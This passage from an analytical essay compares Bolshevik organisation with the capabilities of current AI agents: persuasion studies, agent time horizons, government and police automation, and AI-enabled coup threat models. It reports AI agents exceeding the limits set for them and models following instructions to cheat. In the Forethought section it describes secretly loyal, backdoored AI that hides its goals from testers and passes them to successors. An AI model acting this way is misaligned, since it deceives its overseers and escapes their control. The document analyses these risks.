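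The new power had limits at first. A few months later Lenin tried to expel Alexander Shlyapnikov, by then a leader of the Workers' Opposition, and fell one vote short. To address the economic causes of the unrest, the same congress replaced grain requisitioning with a lower, fixed tax, which began the New Economic Policy. This gave peasants much of what they had wanted on grain, but the party did not grant the demand for free soviet elections.

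### Lenin's model or successive emergencies

McNeal and Gregor trace the outcome to the party Lenin designed in 1902. They argue that the party claimed to understand workers' interests better than workers did and never lost the habits of an underground organisation. They think that once Lenin had refused to share power with other socialists, it was "a small and easy step" to rule party members the same way. In their view, Stalin added little to the system except greater brutality.

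Rabinowitch, working from the Petrograd archives, concludes instead that the Bolsheviks took power with no authoritarian tradition in the party and no plan for how to govern. In his account, the party and the soviets changed gradually as the leaders concentrated on surviving one emergency after another. He also thinks the process was unfinished at the end of the first year and could still have been reversed.

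The party kept tightening its controls after it had won the main campaigns of the civil war, which suggests that emergencies were not the main cause. It banned factions in 1921 and tightened its hold on provincial secretaries and congress delegates in 1922. McNeal and Gregor add that the centre at first justified its interference in local affairs by military need and later stopped justifying it. But 1921 also brought revolt and famine, so Rabinowitch's explanation could be extended to cover at least the ban.

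Comparing provinces would be a stronger test. It would suggest that emergencies were the cause if local party elections disappeared first near the front and survived longer in quiet areas, or that leaders were determined to keep control if elections disappeared wherever an opposition was about to win, whatever the military situation. Samara fits the second pattern, but it is only one province. Private minutes and letters written before each crisis could also show whether the leaders already wanted the powers they later said they had been forced to take.

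The evidence on how the Bolsheviks treated other parties supports McNeal and Gregor. Lenin resisted a broad coalition in November 1917 after the immediate military threat had passed, and he closed the Constituent Assembly before the large campaigns of the civil war. Rabinowitch's account better fits politics within the party, where the leaders lost votes as late as 1920 and Lenin often had to persuade people he could not yet command. Trotsky's record also makes it harder to put the whole blame on Lenin's 1902 pamphlet. He had attacked Lenin's model in 1904, but by 1921 he wanted stricter control of the unions than Lenin did.

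Emergencies can explain why the leaders took particular powers, but not why nobody made them give the powers back. By 1921 the bodies that might have done so were closed, ceremonial or full of people whose careers depended on the centre.

### Whom to trust with which post

In 1902 Lenin had relied on revolutionaries who knew one another's work. That was impossible in a party of several hundred thousand members, most of whom had joined since October, so the apparatus tried to use records instead of personal knowledge to find suitable people. In *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*, Stalin (1923) told the delegates that a correct policy was only half the job, because the party also needed people in each post who understood its directives and accepted them as their own.

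Stalin's figures show how hard such people were to find. The previous congress had ordered a thousand party workers transferred from Moscow to the provinces. The Central Committee registered about 1,500 and, after some pleaded illness or gave other excuses, sent 700. The receiving districts judged 300 of them more or less suitable. Stalin concluded that mass transfers no longer worked and that the department had to examine each person's qualifications.

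Until then the department had dealt only with party committees, and he wanted it to cover every branch of government and industry. It had begun with about 1,300 factory managers. Only 29 percent of them were Communists, but they ran the largest plants, which employed more than 300,000 workers, while the plants run by non-party managers employed at most 250,000. The party could therefore control more than half of that workforce through fewer than 400 managers it trusted.

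The records could show when a man had joined and where he had served, but whether he was reliable depended partly on whom he was expected to obey. An official who owed his post to the Secretariat had good reason to support it at the next congress. Stalin headed the Secretariat from April 1922, according to Archontology.

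## What AI agents can do of the party's persuasive, clerical and police work

Most Bolshevik cadres spent their time talking to people, passing on instructions, keeping files or sorting reports about opponents. In 2026, AI systems can do much of this work when it consists of text and somebody can easily check the result. Researchers have tested them thoroughly as persuaders and programmers. The evidence from government offices and police forces is less complete, and mistakes there usually harm people outside the organisation.

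### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 online participants, compared leading AI models with people, including world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

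In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect on opinion, in points relative to the control group.

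| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament players, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, on a slightly different calculation.

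AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, persuasion depended more on how many claims a persuader made than on how many were true, and participants were bad at spotting false ones.

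Speed would have helped the Bolsheviks less than these results suggest. A 14-minute conversation with each of the garrison's 150,000 soldiers would have taken 35,000 hours, or 35 hours for each of the Military Organization's 1,000 or so members. They could have done this within a few weeks. The party's agitators also did not need 37 facts to deliver their message, and they could address a whole regiment at once.

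The agitators also shared a barracks with many of their listeners. Everyone in the experiments talked to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders an audience already knows and trusts.

Most of the change in opinion also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A party could use AI to talk to the same people repeatedly at little cost, but the researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

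### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and by then neither conversation had a detectable effect on their donations.

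*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, more political set of experiments, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

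The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight approaches in the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures it got came mainly from people who did.

In October 1917 the party had many sympathisers but too few who wanted to fight. AI appears to be good at getting sympathisers to take an easy step, but nobody knows how well it could get them to take a dangerous one, since no ethics committee would let researchers ask participants to risk prison or gunfire. The petition experiments included a small test of effort, in which participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money. Talking to AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no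 longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

Private persuasion may also work less well when an act is dangerous, because people then need to know what others will do. An AI model might persuade a thousand people in private, only for each to wait for the rest to act first. The regiments faced this problem in October, and their public votes were much better evidence than an AI model's assurance that the other regiments were ready, which a soldier would have little reason to believe.

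Agitators also told the leadership how people were likely to behave. AI agents could report on thousands of conversations every day. But the petition results suggest that knowing how many people had changed their minds would do little to help leaders predict how many would act.

A party would also have to get people to talk to its AI. Participants in both sets of experiments were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people's attention may be harder than finding the right way to persuade them. In 1917 workers and soldiers came to meetings because the war and food prices already affected them.

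### How long a task an agent can finish

Planning and coordination are harder to test than persuasion because people rarely agree on how to score them. The best-known measure of an agent's ability to carry out long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR measures that length by how long a human expert takes, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for 16 hours.

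METR tries each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In January METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By May the leading models were near the limit of the test, and METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The results had already become sensitive to METR's analysis by March, when METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

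Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that AI models handle 30-minute tasks almost as easily as 2-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

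A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most work. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours on METR's chart. If such a model's 50 percent horizon were 16 hours, *β* would equal 1, and the model would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks that take an expert up to about ten minutes. This estimate is extrapolated from an assumed curve because METR does not have enough tasks to measure 99 percent reliability.

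Retrying a failed task does not always help. METR examined how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, performed on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor would need to know in advance which tasks the model always fails.

Naam argues mainly that agents do much worse in real workplaces than on METR's test. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. By his calculation, the agents reached 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks implied the same success rate on tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project,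 and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

AI agents have been particularly weak at open-ended work. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and less clearly defined tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a second-hand account, describes one task in which AI models designed new tests for METR to use, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

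A headquarters like the Military Revolutionary Committee's needed both routine coordination and judgement. Agents should already be able to do most of the routine work, such as recording which regiments had reported, which had no commissar and which had received an order, because it consists of short jobs that are easy to check. Deciding in September that it was too early to rise, or in October that the transfer order was the right issue to fight over, is closer to the work on which the models METR tested did badly. A party also gets few chances to learn from such decisions, because one bad mistake can destroy it.

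### One programmer and 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes in detail how one person directed many agents. Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He thought a small team would have needed a year, but the agents did it in 11 days.

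Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. He says Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found convincing signs of this.

The agents needed a good deal of preparation. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and wrote a guide from the discussion. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing agents saw only the changes to the code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

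About two minutes into the first full run, agents working on the same set of files began to remove one another's unfinished changes. Sumner banned the commands that had caused this and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the project. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

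Sumner could supervise 64 agents because software did most of the checking. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked whichever language the program was written in. The agents saved 6,502 sets of changes in 11 days, or one every two and a half minutes around the clock, far more than he could have read. He also knew the program well enough to recognise a bad result, while a metalworker who had to supervise a tsarist general lacked the military knowledge to do so.

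Few of a party's tasks come with such tests. No test can show whether a local secretary will stay loyal in a crisis, or whether a regiment's delegates speak for its soldiers. Using more agents on these questions would mostly produce more reports for the leadership to read.

### AI in government offices

Much of a ministry's work resembles office work in a large company. The consultancy McKinsey found in a 2026 survey that companies were using agents more widely than a year earlier, but that the share reporting any effect on profit had hardly changed. The benefits may take time to appear in company accounts, or staff may spend much of the time they save on checking the agents' work.

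In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day (Government Digital Service, 2025). The Department for Business and Trade (2025) evaluated the same product and found no strong evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

The officials in those trials still did their own jobs, but Australia's "Robodebt" scheme removed most of the people who had checked welfare debts. It used simple rules, not modern AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government replacing clerical judgement with software. From 2016 the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. A person who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the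 other six could therefore appear to have cheated.

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year. The automated system started up to 20,000 a week, and claimants had to prove they owed nothing. The system calculated debts as designed, but the rule it applied was wrong, and the people who might have noticed no longer handled the cases. By the time the government abandoned the method in 2019, it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal.

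In a later American case, in 2025, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then associated with Elon Musk, used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and reported that June that it had marked more than 2,000 contracts. The model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply following his code's output.

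Both cases involved working governments with records and experienced staff. The Bolsheviks who entered the ministries in 1917 had neither. They could have learned from an AI model how a central bank keeps its ledgers, which would have helped people who had only read about banking. They would still have had to find out how many vaults the State Bank had and where the strikers had put the ciphers. METR compares the agents in its tests with new employees or outside contractors who know little about the job's background, and many jobs in a ministry on strike require that background.

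AI could weaken such a strike, especially if the files were already digital and the new rulers could open them. The rulers could keep routine payments and letters going even if fewer officials returned to work. They would still need some of the old staff to explain unusual cases, and might not know which cases were unusual until something went wrong.

### From police files to arrests

The police have to collect and sort information, check suspicions, and then arrest people. AI has made the sorting much easier, because a language model can read far more than the Cheka's clerks could, and in many more languages. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for talk of protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to the Chinese authorities, though OpenAI could not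 verify this.

The best evidence of what happens after the sorting is older and comes from Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where the authorities detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine personal records with reports from checkpoints, cameras and officials. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined the police app connected to the platform. Officials received instructions through the app to investigate people for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their own front door.

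According to a bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the system picked out 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. That week the authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. They locked up about two-thirds of the people on the list, which makes it hard to believe that officials examined each case carefully.

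The system also did not reduce the authorities' need for police. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertised police and security jobs in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016, many times the number in earlier years. The authorities needed people to run checkpoints, visit homes, enter data and guard the camps. These extra staff supplied much of the information that the software sorted.

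Surveillance may save some police work by discouraging people from protesting. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) found that unrest led local governments in China to buy more facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But protesters fear a camera because they expect the police to act on what it records. China's police force was already large and obedient, so the finding is a poor guide to what a new government could do with cameras alone.

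A simple example shows why checking suspects takes so much more work than listing them. Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 who are plotting against the government. A system correctly flags 95 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. The list will contain

- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 plotters, and
- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 innocent people.

Fewer than 9 percent of the names are correct. If an investigator needs two days to check each name, checking the whole list will take almost 22,000 working days, or about a year for 100 investigators. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would shorten the list to 1,949 names, of which just under half would be correct. The numbers are invented, but any search for a rare kind of person has this problem.

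AI can help with part of the checking, such as comparing a suspect's statement with phone or travel records. It is less useful when the only evidence is an informer's word. A government can also decide not to check, as the Soviet security police effectively did when they spent about two minutes on each case. In the first version of the example, it would then arrest more than ten innocent people for every plotter. These arrests would require more officers, guards and cells, and would give thousands of families a new reason to oppose the government.

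### How many people would still be needed

A simple formula brings these limits together. Suppose an organisation has *N* posts, agents can take over a share *s* of them, and one person can oversee *k* automated posts. The number of people it needs is

*N*(1 − *s*) + *Ns*/*k*.

If 60 percent of 100,000 posts are automated and each overseer supervises 50 automated posts, the organisation needs 40,000 people in the remaining posts and 1,200 overseers, or 41,200 people in all. The next table changes these assumptions one or two at a time.

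| Share automated (*s*) | Posts per overseer (*k*) | People in other posts | Overseers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 52,000 |
| 60% | 50 | 40,000 | 1,200 | 41,200 |
| 60% | 500 | 40,000 | 120 | 40,120 |
| 90% | 50 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 11,800 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Once an overseer can handle 50 posts, handling more makes little difference. Raising the number from 50 to 500 reduces the staff needed by 1,080 people, while automating just one more percent of the posts reduces it by 980. An organisation that wants to become very small therefore has to automate the jobs that are hardest to automate.

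The value of *k* depends on how much checking the work requires. If an automated post handles 100 cases a day and 5 percent of them need two minutes of a person's attention, the post takes ten minutes of an overseer's time, so one person working an eight-hour day can manage 48 posts. If each of those cases takes 20 minutes because someone has to telephone a witness, one person can manage fewer than five. Sumner's 64 agents show that a high number is possible in programming, where tests can check the work. An organisation can also raise *k* by skipping the checks, roughly as the Australian government did.

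The formula makes automation look easier than it is, because it treats each post as either automated or not. Most party jobs, like the dues collector's, combined tasks that agents can do with tasks that only a person can do. If agents can do 60 percent of the tasks in every post but cannot fully do any post, *s* is zero until somebody reorganises the jobs.

The Cheka had 90,000 office staff and 126,300 troops at the end of 1921, which allows a rough estimate of how many people agents could have replaced. If agents had taken over 60 percent of the office posts, with one human overseer for every 50 posts taken over, the office would have needed 37,080 people. The whole organisation would have shrunk by about a quarter, from 216,300 to 163,380. If agents had taken over every office post, including those of the interrogators, the Cheka would still have needed about 128,000 people, nearly all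 of them soldiers.

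## Armed force, obedience and control of the AI systems

AI agents could have done most of the work of the Cheka's clerks, but not that of the soldiers who guarded its prisons. An agent can find an address and draft a warrant, but someone still has to make the arrest. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks needed sailors to occupy the State Bank, and needed the soldiers guarding it not to resist.

Robots might one day replace the sailors. The guards are a harder problem, because whether they resist depends on whose orders they follow, and that would still be true if they were machines.

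### How few soldiers a coup can need

Some coups have needed very few armed people. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, gives three African examples. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Hadshar lists reasons other troops may stay out, including fear of bloodshed, threats to key commanders, apparent public support for the plotters, and confusion that lasts until it is too late.

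These numbers omit much of the context. Jerry Rawlings, the leader in Ghana, had already ruled the country in 1979 and was popular with soldiers. In Gabon, French troops put M'Ba back in office within days.

AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* draws on Singh's theory of coups. In it, Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar, says a tenth of an army can defeat a majority that prefers the old government, as long as the members of that majority do not know what the others think. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises an opposite case, Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023. Prigozhin had thousands of experienced mercenaries and met little resistance, but no large army units joined him, and he gave up within a day.

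### Robots and autonomous weapons

No army has yet replaced its infantry with machines. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden judged that military AI systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. They added that armies design these systems to follow instructions and make human operators responsible for staying within the law.

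Ukraine has gone further than most countries in using robots in combat. In July 2025 its Third Assault Brigade claimed to have taken Russian prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots. The brigade still needed soldiers to control the machines, but they could do so from a distance, out of danger.

Hadshar cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30 percent chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030. One such system would be far less than the force needed to occupy a capital.

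Guarding buildings and prisoners may be harder to automate than firing at a target. Today's robots cannot do everything a guard does, such as searching a prisoner or judging whether a crowd is about to rush the gate, and Forethought accepts that they would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. Guarding a post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so using a robot would cost about $158,000 a year at the higher rate and less than $9,000 at the lower one.

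Governments own most advanced military machines, their armed forces operate them, and contractors build and update them. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different kinds of equipment, rather than robots replacing soldiers one for one. A party with no army would have to get control of these systems from the people who already had it, much as the Bolsheviks got control of the garrison.

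### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

Forethought's central argument is that even dictators have needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to administer, and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Regiments did so when they rejected Kerensky's transfer order, as did the clerks who walked out of the State Bank. If AI could do all the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

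Davidson gives Ghana as an example of this check working. A military government there faced such widespread opposition that it handed power back to a more democratic one. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could have replaced the people who refused to cooperate.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would have to outperform the best human experts at weapons development, military control, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and operate robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought notes that experts disagree about when this might happen, but that many researchers and industry leaders consider it plausible within five or ten years.

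Forethought estimates that if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers.

The report describes three ways in which a few people could use such systems to take power.

| Method | How it would work | Who could use it |
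|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | AI systems in the army or government put one person's orders first | Heads of state and senior officers |
| Secret loyalty | Developers build in a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find | Mainly leaders of AI projects |
| Exclusive access | A few people have much more capable AI than anyone else | Leaders of AI projects and senior officials |

A head of state might use the first method openly. He could argue that military robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and push this through during a crisis with a foreign rival. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text, written without robots in mind, would forbid such an arrangement.

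A secretly loyal AI system would resemble Malinovsky, the tsarist police agent on the Bolshevik Central Committee, but a company might supply thousands of copies of it to many institutions. According to Forethought, the system could also help build its successors and pass its hidden loyalty on to them. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover.

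Davidson suggests that a coup might need only 10 percent of the machines to be loyal to its leaders if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designers might well choose inaction as a cautious default, but the garrison's inaction in October left the Provisional Government defenceless. To protect a government, military systems would sometimes have to recognise a coup and act against it.

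### What an outside movement could use

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. All of them already hold powerful positions. In the summer of 1917, the Bolsheviks had no state, no army of their own and nothing like a leading AI company, so most of Forethought's argument would not apply to a movement like theirs.

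Three of the report's four ways to seize power with military AI work only if the state's own forces have already deployed it. The fourth is to build a new force in secret, which would require a lead in AI and industry that only a government or a top developer could have. An outside movement could still use AI for strategy, propaganda and legal research, but so could its opponents. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities.

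Automating an army would also rule out the method the Bolsheviks used in 1917, which was to win over soldiers who wanted land and feared the front. Machines would have left Petrograd when Kerensky ordered it, and Trotsky could not have won them over at a meeting in the Peter and Paul Fortress. A modern party would have to win over the people who controlled the machines' instructions. They would be far fewer than the soldiers in the garrison, but the government would choose them carefully and watch them closely.

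AI that is already available may help the people in power more than it helps their challengers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different types of regime, finds that the features supporting authoritarian rule do not depend on advanced or even accurate AI. These features include the use of existing administrative and military organisations, which a movement outside government does not have.

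Some writers think outsiders could still be dangerous because they could cause disruption. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Forethought's report, one reader is as worried about hackers taking control of AI systems as about the leaders of AI companies. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, can find and exploit software flaws. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a spring 2026 forum post by a newcomer to the field, argues that as such abilities spread, fewer people will be needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment.

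A comment on the LessWrong version of *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* suggests that the countries most at risk have weak governments, digital systems that depend on a few critical points, and poor control over the military. Petrograd in October 1917 had close equivalents of all three. But most of the garrison had already stopped obeying the government by the time the MRC cut off the Winter Palace's telephones. In July, most of the garrison had not yet done so, and neutral regiments turned against the Bolsheviks' supporters when they caused serious disorder.

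Disruption is therefore most useful to a movement that already has wide support or faces a collapsing state. In November 2025, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* concluded that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. That was before Mythos, so the judgement needs updating for cyberattacks, but better hacking tools would not give a small group enough people to run a country.

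### Objections and replies

Filan asks why other people would not use equally good AI to stop a coup. Davidson answers that good software is no use without the authority to install it. If a president has legal control of the army's robots, his opponents cannot load their own systems onto them. This answer applies to heads of state, but not to a movement that controls no robots.

Filan also doubts that company leaders would trust a secretly loyal AI. If they could train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else, they should worry that it was hiding other goals from them. He thinks even a 5 percent chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replies that a company could have better tests than outsiders, and that he expects developers to be able to train secret loyalties into AI before it can deceive them on its own. But he concedes that plotters would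 have to get their AI into the armed forces faster than their rivals, and that fear of hidden goals might hold them back.

Davidson himself points out further difficulties for a company. Someone might find its secret years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. The company would also have to control many different weapon systems while military contractors checked the designs, which he thinks "might be really hard". He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. Soldiers have always had to operate the weapons, and governments buy from several companies. He thinks automation and a shrinking number of leading AI companies could remove both obstacles.

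Hadshar lists more general reasons why power might stay widely distributed. AI may never become capable enough, or it may not speed up AI research enough to give one developer a lasting lead. Courts, voters, the press and other powerful people would also have strong reasons to resist. She considers the risk high enough to be very concerning but "far from guaranteed".

Warnings about coups could make coups more likely. Hadshar acknowledges that such warnings might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. One LessWrong reader adds that leaders who fear a coup may respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. The Bolsheviks similarly justified the Cheka as a defence against people who wanted to overthrow them, and it helped them keep everyone else out of power.

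Hadshar doubts that a coup would be necessary. Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her describes her concern that elections, laws and strikes could survive but lose their force once large projects no longer needed human workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar's explanation is that people would have no labour to withhold, which depends on automation going much further than it has so far. In 1918 the Bolsheviks broke the civil servants' strike partly by becoming almost the only employer, but they still had to give the strikers their jobs back.

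### What developers tell agents to refuse

AI agents do not automatically obey whoever gives them a task, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, highlights the document's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

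The rule is meant to preserve the check that Forethought fears losing, but Anthropic writes the rule, trains the model and can change both. A critic writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the people, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this.

The rule also requires an agent to know what is illegitimate. Askell and colleagues suggest considering whether someone gains power by a fair process, remains accountable, and acts openly. In October 1917 these tests would have given no clear answer. Nobody had elected the Provisional Government. Workers and soldiers had elected the Petrograd Soviet, but most Russians had no vote in it. The Bolsheviks also hid their plans by describing them as defensive. Forethought raises the same difficulty when it asks what AI should do if rival authorities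 disagree about what is legal.

An AI agent would have had little reason to refuse most of the work that cadres did, such as editing a newspaper, keeping a membership list or recording which regiments had sent delegates. Forethought warns that some misuse closely resembles legal activities such as lobbying, and may become apparent only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that companies log how people use their systems and review the logs for suspicious patterns.

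AI models may be less likely than people to refuse even a plainly wrong request. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants instruct either a person or a language model to report results in tasks where cheating earned more money. The models were far more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The experiments involved small sums of money and models that are now out of date, so they cannot show what a current agent would do if asked to help with a coup. They do suggest that replacing people with AI can unintentionally remove some refusals.

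Refusing to help is different from resisting. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, also asks that Claude models not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. There are good reasons for this, since few people would want AI systems to decide for themselves when to oppose a government. But such a system would then protect a country mostly by declining to take part, and a plotter with enough people or other AI systems might not need its help.

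### Who can switch the agents off

Most people use the leading models through computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The provider can monitor what users do and close their accounts, as OpenAI did when it found people building a tool to watch for protests. A party that relied on agents running on these models for its correspondence, records and planning could lose all its agents at once.

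In October 1917 soldiers reopened the Bolshevik printing works within hours of the government's raid. A modern party that relied on AI agents could not send soldiers to recover a closed account, because the model would run in someone else's data centre.

Companies also decide who can use their most capable models. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos to its own staff and a few customers. It later gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The forum post on Mythos calls this responsible but objects that a private company was deciding, without agreed public rules, who could defend themselves.

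Governments can pressure AI providers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by declaring it a supply chain risk. A company can therefore refuse even a powerful government, but the consequences may be severe.

Providers do not have complete control either. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had exceeded the limits set for them. A party's leaders would usually know less about a model than the company that trained it, so they would have more trouble telling whether its agents were following their instructions.

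### Models that anyone can run

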